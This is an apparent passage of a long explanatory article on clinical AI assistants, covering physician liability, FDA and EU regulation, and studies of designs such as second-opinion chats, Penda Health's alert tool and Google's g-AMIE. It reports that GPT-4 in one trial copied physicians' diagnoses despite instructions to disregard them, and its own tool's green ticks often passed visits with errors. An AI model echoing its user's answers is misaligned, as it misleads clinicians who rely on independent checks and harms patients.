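These 21 physicians volunteered to be interviewed, so their views may not be typical of everyone in the pilot. Hu and colleagues asked them about ethics, not lawsuits. A drafted message is also easy to accept responsibility for, because the physician often knows the patient and can rewrite any sentence. The same physicians might not accept responsibility for a dose they had no time to check, or a tool their hospital required them to use.

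### What the AMA proposes

The AMA has objected for years to placing all the liability on physicians. Ehrenfeld told TechNation that one might imagine why a manufacturer or software developer would be enthusiastic about that arrangement. He told Law360 that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to reduce the harm.

At the end of October 2026, the association set out a framework based on that idea. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy clinical AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The framework's central argument is that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms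 patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA went further and asked for federal and state laws that protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer, technology vendor or other organization requires physicians to use a particular product and the product makes a harmful error, the policy would hold that organization responsible. *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports an earlier version of this demand, that liability and incentives be clearly aligned where the use of AI is mandatory.

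The AMA's case is strongest when a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. If the software pulled those inputs from the record by itself, the physician may be unable to verify them. Something similar could happen with gentamicin if an assistant linked to the chart used only the latest creatinine and did not show which result it had used.

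The proposal would do less for a doctor who chooses to consult a chat-format assistant. The rule on mandatory use wouldn't apply, and the doctor would have typed in the patient's details personally. The protection for using a product "as intended" could also offer little. If a developer's terms require clinicians to verify every answer, a doctor who skipped the check did not use the product as intended and would lose the protection. The law would then protect doctors mainly when they had time to check everything.

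An injured patient might also have nobody to sue if a new law protected the doctor and a licence like the one in Alabama protected the developer. The AMA says responsibility should fall on manufacturers and vendors, which is why compulsory insurance for developers is an essential part of the proposal. If a legislature protected physicians but dropped the insurance requirement, patients would be worse off than they are now.

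### The case for leaving it with the clinician

The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society argue in a framework from August that doctors must remain central to patient care, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) presents those responsibilities as fundamental to the profession. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. If AI is only a tool and the doctor makes the decision, a patient can reasonably expect the doctor to take responsibility for that decision.

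The clinician is also often the last person who can prevent the harm. NSO's slides list the opportunity to catch an error as one of the factors that determine an AI tool's risk. The doctor in the gentamicin case could see the previous night's creatinine, talk to the man and order a blood level before the second dose, and the developer could do none of these. A doctor who could not be sued might also check less, and patients would lose one of the few safeguards that operate before the drug reaches them.

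That argument depends on clinicians being able to detect the errors they are liable for, and in experiments they have missed most of them. Liability gives clinicians a reason to worry about these errors, and perhaps to avoid the tool, but it doesn't help them detect the errors. The developer may be able to prevent the same errors far more easily. For example, it could make the assistant ask for a second creatinine result whenever a doctor requests a gentamicin dose, which would benefit every later patient.

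Under Ehrenfeld's test, who is best placed to reduce the harm therefore depends on the mistake. If a doctor leaves out the evening result, the doctor was best placed to include it. If both results are in the chat and the assistant still applies the wrong formula, the developer can correct the fault for everyone, although a competent doctor had a chance to catch it. Shared liability suits the second case better than making either the doctor or the developer pay for everything.

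Hospitals and developers each favor an approach that would leave more of the work or cost to others. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because many are a "black box" whose flaws are hard to identify from outside. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, is asking the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current methods of evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

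Hospitals control how long a doctor has for each patient, which neither doctors nor developers can change. A hospital that introduces an assistant, shortens appointments because it expects the assistant to save time, and tells its doctors to verify every answer has not left them enough time to do so. If a doctor then misses a rising creatinine, the shortened appointment is as much a cause of any resulting injury as the chat.

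## What do regulators require a clinician to be able to check?

In the United States, software that lets clinicians check its advice can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. Companies that sell medical devices must follow Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, and they generally need the agency's permission before selling riskier devices. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including some clinical decision support. A developer whose software qualifies doesn't have to show the FDA how often the software's answers are right.

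### The four conditions

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on the exemption. The software must meet all four conditions in the law:

| Condition | What the law requires | In the gentamicin case |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | The software does not analyze medical images, raw signals from lab tests, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment | It may use a creatinine result, but not a continuous heart tracing |
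| Medical information | It displays, analyzes or prints information about a patient, or other medical information | It may use the man's weight and a dosing guideline |
| Support for a professional | It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | The user is a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, not the patient |
| Independent review | It is intended to let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, and not to have them rely primarily on it | The doctor can see which results, formula and dosing table the assistant used |

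Independent review is the hardest condition for a chat-format assistant to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and how they built and validated it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and which data are missing or unexpected. Developers can use another approach if it still allows independent review.

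One of the agency's examples is a program that ranks treatments for depression using the results of clinical studies. It remains a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify which studies best match the patient. By that standard, a chat assistant that cites a paper the doctor can't open might also count as a device.

Pointing out missing data is also harder in a chat. A form can flag an empty box, but a free-text question has no fixed list of facts to include. The recommendation is still a good one, because if the assistant had stated that its gentamicin dose used a creatinine of 1.7 and assumed that level was steady, a doctor who remembered the previous night's 0.7 would have had a fair chance of catching the mistake.

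The condition on signals makes it unclear whether software that compares two creatinine results is exempt from regulation. The FDA regulates software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of blood tests over 24 hours, partly because it considers the series a "pattern". But its examples of exempt software include a program that suggests fluids after interpreting a hospital patient's daily blood panel, which normally includes creatinine. Comparing two creatinine results seems closer to the daily panel, though a cautious developer might want the FDA to confirm this.

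### What changed in 2026

The FDA issued the new guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. It replaced a 2022 version that developers had criticized as too strict. The law did not change. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA did not ask for public comment before issuing the guidance, which is unusual for changes of this size.

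| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Regulated as a device | Still outside the exemption, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| A risk score for a disease | Regulated as a device | The FDA won't enforce device rules in some cases |
| Advice for urgent decisions | Regulated, because the FDA did not count it as support for a professional | Regulated, because the professional lacks time to review it |
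| Explaining the basis | Extensive disclosure | Detail suited to the user, with the most relevant information first |

The FDA chose not to enforce the rules rather than decide that a single recommendation meets the law's conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that this leaves the agency free to change its mind.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the changes as a way to promote innovation in AI, but the guidance barely mentions AI. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by Covington, a law firm that advises device companies, criticizes the guidance for not addressing medical chatbots for clinicians. An FDA official, Aneesh Deoras, gave a partial answer at a public meeting in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). He said software that uses a language model may meet the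 review condition if it "can sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis for its recommendations, but he did not say how much is sufficient.

### One conversation, three kinds of answer

Suppose the doctor first asks what the guidelines recommend for gentamicin in patients with impaired kidneys, and the assistant summarizes a guideline and links to the current version. This answer is the easiest to exempt, because the FDA's examples of exempt software include programs that match a patient's details to guidelines, provided that the clinician can review the basis for the recommendation. The summary could still be wrong, but the doctor can check it against the guideline.

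The doctor then asks which antibiotic this man should have, and the assistant names one. The FDA considers a specific treatment instruction to be more than support for a professional's judgement, so the answer falls outside the exemption. But the agency won't enforce the device rules if that drug is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other conditions. Its example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

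The FDA's leniency toward assistants that name only one drug may not apply if two drugs would do. Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how a developer should decide whether only one is appropriate. The doctor may want the assistant to answer that question. The developer could avoid the problem by having the assistant always list several options. That might satisfy the FDA without making doctors' decisions any safer, since the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues were most likely to repeat GPT-4's mistakes when it gave them a list.

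Software that advises a doctor on what to do when a patient's blood pressure collapses fails the condition that a clinician be able to review the basis for its advice, because the FDA considers a professional unlikely to have enough time to do so in an emergency. For the same reason, the FDA regulates software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm, and software that recommends an antidote for poisoning with digoxin, a heart drug. An assistant designed for patients like the one in septic shock in the study by Rahdari and colleagues would probably be regulated as a device too.

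It is unclear when a decision counts as urgent. The FDA regulates software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, but Deoras said that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the review condition. Use in acute care also doesn't automatically make software a device. A first dose of gentamicin for a serious infection could therefore count as urgent or not.

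These three answers came from the same assistant in one conversation. The FDA can regulate one function of a product and not the others, which works well if each function has its own button. In a chat, the doctor's next sentence can change the function, but the developer had to decide long before then whether the product was a device.

Doctors might ask the assistant about emergencies even if the developer's terms of use exclude them. The developer could program it to refuse urgent questions, but a question like "gentamicin dose, clearance 43" doesn't show whether the patient is stable or dying. Refusing would also leave some doctors without help when they most want it. The alternative is to treat the assistant as a device and seek whatever authorization it needs.

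### Is the chance to review a real safeguard?

The legal test is whether the developer intends clinicians to be able to review a recommendation, regardless of how often they do so or whether they find the errors. In several of the FDA's examples of exempt software, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice. The software can still be exempt if the professional lacks that time or training.

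The FDA says in its guidance that urgency increases automation bias because people can't properly consider other information. But a doctor can be short of time even when the patient's condition isn't urgent. A question about a long-term blood pressure drug could wait until tomorrow, yet the doctor may have two minutes to answer it because six people are in the waiting room. The FDA judges urgency by the decision the software is meant to support, so its guidance does not cover this kind of time pressure.

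Even with enough time, clinicians often miss errors. Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients let through about 70% of the errors. If a doctor reviewed half of an assistant's answers and caught 30% of the errors in those, review would stop only 15% of all the errors. The exemption treats this assistant the same as one whose errors doctors nearly always catch.

A developer could measure the difference by planting errors in realistic answers, giving clinicians as much time as they have on a normal day, and counting how many errors they catch. The guidance says some developers may need to test usability, but Deoras said the FDA had no specific recommendations on which tests would show that a product meets the review condition. The agency may ask for such evidence if it doubts that a product qualifies.

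There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Doctors misread textbooks too, and few people would want the FDA to approve every new edition. The review condition gives developers a reason to show their sources and assumptions, which makes checking faster for the doctors who do it. The government can also bring software back under device rules if it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

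The comparison with textbooks is weaker for an assistant that writes a new answer for each patient. Editors review a textbook's dosing table before publication, and thousands of readers can notice mistakes afterward. The doctor may be the only person who sees a particular chat answer. Exemption from device rules doesn't protect that doctor from a malpractice claim. Gonzalez and Newberger, who welcome much of the new guidance, still question whether the FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses from software that nobody has properly validated.

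### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper contains 26 questions and no new rules. MedTech Dive reports that the agency had authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which don't use generative AI.

The FDA proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing the user, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The FDA recognizes that the boundary between informing and directing may be gradual. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency also asks about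 conversations that become more directive and tools used by generalists rather than specialists. A generalist may be less able to notice a subtle error, so the same answer could carry more risk in a family doctor's office than in a kidney clinic.

The FDA is also considering tests modelled on how doctors qualify. A product would first undergo standard tests of its knowledge, reasoning and safety. The developer would then confirm that it works in clinical settings, for example through "shadow deployment", in which the software runs alongside normal care without affecting it. Shadow deployment could show how often the assistant is wrong. But because no doctor acts on its answers, measuring how often doctors catch its errors would require a study in which clinicians use the product.

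The FDA might be able to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This might suit assistants whose underlying model changes often. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring would have to go beyond waiting for complaints, since doctors can't report errors they haven't noticed. The paper suggests having clinicians review samples of a product's output, which could find some of these errors.

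Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA left open whether a chat-format assistant is a medical device and that formal policy could take months or years. The agency also didn't address whether it would need new legal powers.

Patients, health care providers and device companies had submitted hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed in October, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The AMA has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. That is compatible with the FDA's proposal, but almost everyone in the debate can support risk-based oversight while disagreeing about which products are risky.

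Device makers want less change. Their trade group, AdvaMed, has asked the FDA to keep its current methods, as it did in January 2025. At that time, the American College of Radiology argued that the FDA needed to update its approval routes for generative AI, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*. In an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting after products go on sale, while medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, MedTech Dive reports. Making manufacturers responsible would spare doctors extra paperwork, but manufacturers can't see what happened to a patient unless hospitals tell them.

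### How the European Union differs

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating a patient. Software that informs such decisions is normally at least class IIa, which means an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if the decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, this rule could put software that advises on gentamicin doses in class III, because the drug can permanently damage hearing. In practice, under official guidance, the class also depends on how strongly the software influences the decision.

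A tool that only searches a library of guidelines may not be a device in the EU either. An assistant that applies a guideline to one patient probably is a device, whether it names one drug or several and whether or not the case is urgent. The EU therefore avoids some of the FDA's difficult distinctions, though it regulates many more products as a result. But whether a product is regulated also depends on the maker's stated purpose, so a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical use can fall outside the rules even if doctors use it every day.

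The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs independent assessment. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Hospitals and other organizations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

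In the United States, software can fall outside device regulation if clinicians are able to review its advice. In the EU, human oversight is an extra requirement for software that is already regulated. The EU approach is safer if clinicians miss many errors, because someone else has also assessed the product, but it doesn't guarantee that clinicians will have time to check. A hospital could argue that the "support" EU law requires means training and a help desk, while a doctor with ten minutes per patient could argue that it has to include time.

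A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these high-risk duties for hospitals and developers, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Until August 2028, a European doctor who uses an assistant that counts as a medical device has the protection of the device rules, but not of the AI Act's duty of human oversight.

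## Which designs meet the objections?

Regulators can require that clinicians be able to check an assistant's advice, but the design of the software largely determines how long a check takes and which errors it exposes. Usually the doctor asks, the assistant answers, and the doctor decides how much to check. Researchers and companies have proposed five changes: the doctor answers first, the software checks the doctor's work in the background, a physician approves an AI-drafted plan later, each statement links to its source, or the software asks for missing facts before it answers. Their tests used different tasks and measures, so the results don't support a ranking of the designs, but they show what a clinician has to do under each one.

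### The doctor answers first

Doctors may defer more to an AI suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a way to avoid this with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, between December 2024 and January 2025. They gave GPT-4 long instructions for working with a physician but did not retrain it.

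Physicians in the "second opinion" group first worked through a vignette with their usual resources. They wrote three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chat. The model returned its own analysis and a table showing whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the model or both, with a short critique. After any further exchanges with the model, the physicians had to keep or revise their answers. The "first opinion" group pasted in the case at the start and saw the model's analysis before answering.

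In the gentamicin case, such a table might show that the doctor planned one dose, then a blood test to check the drug level, because the patient's kidneys were failing, while the model proposed 490 mg every 36 hours. The doctor would see the difference at once and could go straight to the disputed assumption about kidney function.

Physicians in the second-opinion group scored 75% on their first answers and 82% on their final ones, an adjusted gain of 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6). The first-opinion group scored 85%, which was not significantly different from the second-opinion group's final score. But the first-opinion group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient. Answering first did not lead to better decisions in this trial, and may have led to worse ones.

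That result is less surprising given that the model alone scored 87%. When advice is usually right, people who follow it more closely score higher. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the advice, so their trial can't show whether answering first protects doctors from the model's mistakes, which is the main reason to have them answer first. After consulting the model, the second-opinion group scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12.

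The trial used the same vignettes and scoring as the first trial by Goh and colleagues, in which ordinary GPT-4 brought no significant gain. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the difference, which is plausible, but 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. The second-opinion group also got a second look at every case, and no group did so without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

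The design also has a flaw. The model seems to have copied the physician's diagnoses, although it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time in the second-opinion group, compared with 3% in the first-opinion group.

A model's agreement with a doctor is much less informative if the model sometimes copies the doctor's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor is wrong in 20% of cases and an independent model in 10%, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer half the time. They agree on a right answer in 72% of cases and on a wrong one in 1%, so an agreed answer has about a 1.4% chance of being wrong. If the model instead repeats the doctor's answer in 40% of cases and answers independently in the rest, the two agree more often, but the chance that an agreed answer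 is wrong rises to about 10%.

A developer could probably prevent much of this by having the model analyze the case in a separate conversation before it receives the doctor's answer. Missing tables may be harder to fix. The model left out the comparison altogether in 10% of second-opinion cases, even though its instructions required it.

The second-opinion design does little to help doctors who are short of time. Second-opinion cases took an average of 688 seconds and first-opinion cases 631, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was significant. On a ward, doctors would also have to type out a judgement they don't normally write down.

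The typed judgement could help a doctor who is later sued, because it shows that they reasoned independently. But the table also records every disagreement. If the model was right and the doctor overruled it, the patient's lawyer would have the evidence that seemed to sway mock jurors.

### Software that interrupts only when it suspects an error

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits an AI tool that double-checks her work with helping her catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She said the child would otherwise have gone home.

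The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network whose trial of consultation times appeared earlier. Its first version, in 2024, gave advice when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda rebuilt it to run without a request. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the record software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a ringing bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a box that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they don't have to take its advice.

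If a doctor ordered 490 mg of gentamicin, software could display a red box warning that the patient's creatinine had more than doubled overnight. Unlike a chat-format assistant, it could warn a doctor who had not thought to ask, but only if the notes it received included both creatinine results.

Penda's staff first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. They added the green tick late in development because clinicians kept pausing in case a warning was coming.

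Korom and colleagues then studied nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians the tool, and ran it silently for the rest. Independent physicians who did not know which group a visit came from rated a sample of 5,666 records. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

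That sounds like a very large benefit, partly because the raters found so many errors. Korom's figures imply that the raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained one. The raters also judged care from the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better record-keeping. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

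The green tick is also less reassuring than it looks. Raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the treatment was green, compared with 54% for yellow and 68% for red. The colours do track the risk of error, but a clinician who took green as approval would often be mistaken.

### When there are too many alerts

Alert fatigue was a problem from the start. In testing, dismissing one red box triggered another check of the clinician's unfinished notes, which could produce a string of pointless warnings. The model also required more detailed patient histories than the clinics normally took, until Penda loosened the threshold. Some complaints continued after these changes. One clinician kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

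A more sensitive tool can prevent fewer errors if people stop heeding it. This invented example covers 1,000 visits, 50 of which contain a dangerous error:

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors flagged | 30 | 45 |
| False alarms | 20 | 255 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 60% | 15% |
| Share of correct alerts that clinicians act on | 80% | 40% |
| Dangerous errors prevented | 24 | 18 |

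The loose threshold catches 50% more errors, but the clinicians have learned that most alerts are wrong, so they dismiss many of the correct ones.

Clinicians at Penda disregarded many alerts, even though Penda's reviewers considered them generally good. During the first month, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts than among those who couldn't. Treatment errors fell by 4.3%, which was not statistically significant. The tool's slow responses were part of the cause, and Penda fixed them. It also appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and told them how their share of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to about 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the comparison group.

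The 13% reduction in treatment errors therefore comes from both the software and a good deal of management. A hospital that only switched on a similar tool might get results closer to those of the first month.

Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts over time. The share of visits in which the first check of any part of the notes came back red fell from 45% to 35%. They may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or learned what to write to avoid an alert. Even at 35%, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would get a red alert in about seven visits.

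One infant in the group with the tool died after a visit in which the software issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because they did not always appear on screen at that early stage.

### The later trial in the same clinics

In a trial funded by the Gates Foundation, Agweyu and colleagues tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with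 the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The clearer improvements in the trial were in the clinicians' work. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records and were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had worked with the tool. Clinicians who had the tool also spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, which more than covered the four cents the model cost to run.

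The same panel examined 1,000 red alerts. It considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. Most of the alerts were sound, so false alarms can't explain why clinicians so often didn't follow the advice fully. Some may have been tired of interruptions. Others may have had practical reasons; in the earlier study, for example, some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine.

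The effect on time is uncertain. In the first study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the software ran most often. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians don't have to spend time typing a question, but those who act on an alert still have to rethink the plan, and the benefit seems to come from that rethinking.

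Clinicians can reject every alert, so they remain responsible. A red box that they must acknowledge creates a particularly clear record that they saw the warning. Penda used such records for coaching. In a malpractice case, a patient's lawyer could use them to show that the clinician dismissed a correct warning.

### A physician approves the plan later

Google researchers tried separating the conversation with the patient from the medical decision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text. It first takes a general history, then asks questions to distinguish between likely diagnoses, and finally summarizes the patient's answers so that the patient can correct any mistakes. A second AI program screens every message and rewrites any that give individual medical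 advice.

When the interview ends, g-AMIE drafts a medical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan. A physician opens these at a convenient time, on a screen that also shows the full transcript. The physician can edit the note, then send the message or arrange to speak to the patient. Nothing about the diagnosis or treatment reaches the patient without the physician's approval.

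The researchers tested g-AMIE with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. A group of 20 less experienced primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same ban on giving advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 82% of scenarios according to an automated rating, compared with 53% for the physicians and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The comparison favors the software because the clinicians had no training in this way of working and rarely interview patients by text.

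Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study. But the physicians declined to send the message in 4 of the 60 scenarios. If each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the average saving would fall to about a third. The physicians could also review cases without a patient waiting in front of them, which may matter as much as the time saved.

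The review did not work well as a safeguard. Physicians thought about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed clinically significant edits, but independent raters judged that editing g-AMIE's notes failed to improve the diagnosis in 93% of scenarios and made it worse in 22%. The raters considered the physician's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases, although this was better than the result for notes written by clinicians.

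Some of this has innocent explanations. A correct diagnosis leaves little to improve, and many edits served other purposes, such as shortening the note or adding advice on when to seek urgent care. The raters and reviewers may also have disagreed about what a good note contains. Vedadi and colleagues report that the physicians consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, which is encouraging. But these results are weak evidence that a physician's approval makes an AI diagnosis much safer.

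The physicians also found the work mentally tiring, partly because g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than the clinicians did. In interviews, the physicians said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. A doctor reviewing a transcript can't just ask one more question, as they could in an ordinary consultation, and has to either approve the plan or start another consultation.

According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This design follows that advice and leaves all responsibility with the physician. It may make the physician's position worse, because they answer for a diagnosis they did not make in a patient they have never met.

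It would also help little with the gentamicin question. A man with a serious infection can't wait for a doctor to reach his case in a queue, and an interview wouldn't reveal last night's creatinine level.

### Links from each statement to its source

Many medical assistants already list references, but a doctor who opens a 12-page paper still has to find the relevant sentence. A more precise design links each statement in the answer to the passage that supports it. For example, clicking on the dosing interval "every 36 hours" would open the dosing table at the right row. The software could also mark any statement for which it found no supporting passage.

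Linking to the source mainly helps with the first of Ashoo's three verification steps, confirming that the source exists and contains the claim. It can help a little with the second, checking the interpretation, if the link shows enough surrounding text for the doctor to notice, for example, that the study excluded people with kidney disease. It hardly helps with the third, deciding whether the conclusion suits the patient.

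The time saved could still be worthwhile. In the earlier illustration, a full check took 150 seconds, and a doctor who checked every answer lost 30 seconds per question. If 60 of those 150 seconds were spent finding the right passages, and links cut that to 10, a full check would take 100 seconds and the same doctor would save 20 seconds per question.

The danger is that completing the easiest step will be mistaken for completing all three. In the gentamicin example, precise links would have taken the doctor to two accurate passages in a few seconds, but they might also have made the doctor more confident in the mistake.

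Links to the patient's own data would have been more useful in that case. If "creatinine 1.7" linked to the man's list of results, the doctor would see 0.7 from the previous evening in the next row. Google's review screen similarly shows the transcript beside the draft note, and the physicians who used it corrected invented details. But Vedadi and colleagues gave every reviewer the transcript, so their study can't show how much it helped.

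Easy access to the evidence also doesn't guarantee a quicker review. The physicians in the study by Zhang and colleagues had the relevant data beside each section of the draft, but on average they rated the process no faster than writing the report themselves.

Links to sources can help doctors worried about liability show what the advice was based on, and help a developer argue that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. They also make it harder to excuse a doctor who did not open them.

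### Questions before answers

When a doctor leaves out an important fact, a chat-format assistant usually answers anyway. A group led by Leo Anthony Celi, a physician and researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the software to ask for the fact instead. Celi told MIT News that doctors now use AI "as an oracle" and could use it "as a coach". Miller and Masarie made much the same complaint about the "Greek oracle" in 1990.

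The group calls its design BODHI, for bridging, open, discerning, humble and inquiring. Cajas Ordoñez, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overconfidence*, set out the reasoning behind it, arguing that systems built only to score well on benchmarks often hide their ignorance behind fluent answers. In practice, BODHI is a set of instructions added to an existing model. They tell it to behave differently depending on how complex the case is and how confident the model is, as the group's website, *BODHI Framework*, explains:

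| | Model is confident | Model is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Routine case | Answer, and keep monitoring | Ask for missing information and review the case |
| Complex case | Stay watchful and consider alternatives | Refer the case to a human expert |

The group tested the instructions on 200 difficult cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for evaluating models. GPT-4.1 mini asked an appropriate clarifying question in 7.8% of its answers without the instructions and in 97.3% with them, and its overall quality score rose by 16.6 percentage points. GPT-4o mini went from never asking to asking about 74% of the time, but its quality score rose by only 2.2 points, so asking more questions evidently doesn't guarantee much better answers. Both models are small, and neither is recent.

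The group calls these results preliminary. Maximin Lange, one of the researchers, cautioned in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that they have tested the framework only on vignettes. They have not yet tried it with clinicians in real clinical work.

Asking for more information in 97% of cases is impressive only if nearly every case lacked something important. The group believes nearly every case did, since it says on its website that a model should ideally ask in nearly all of them. But many questions in a hospital are already complete. Researchers would need to include such questions and count how often the model answers them without asking for more. Otherwise, clinicians could develop a chat version of alert fatigue and type anything to get past the model's questions.

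The table also depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. Lange described watching models give recommendations for unfamiliar kinds of patients with the same confidence scores as for textbook cases. A model that makes this mistake would use the wrong column of the table and ask no questions. The gentamicin calculation looks routine, and the formula needs only one creatinine result, so a confident model might give the dose without asking anything first.

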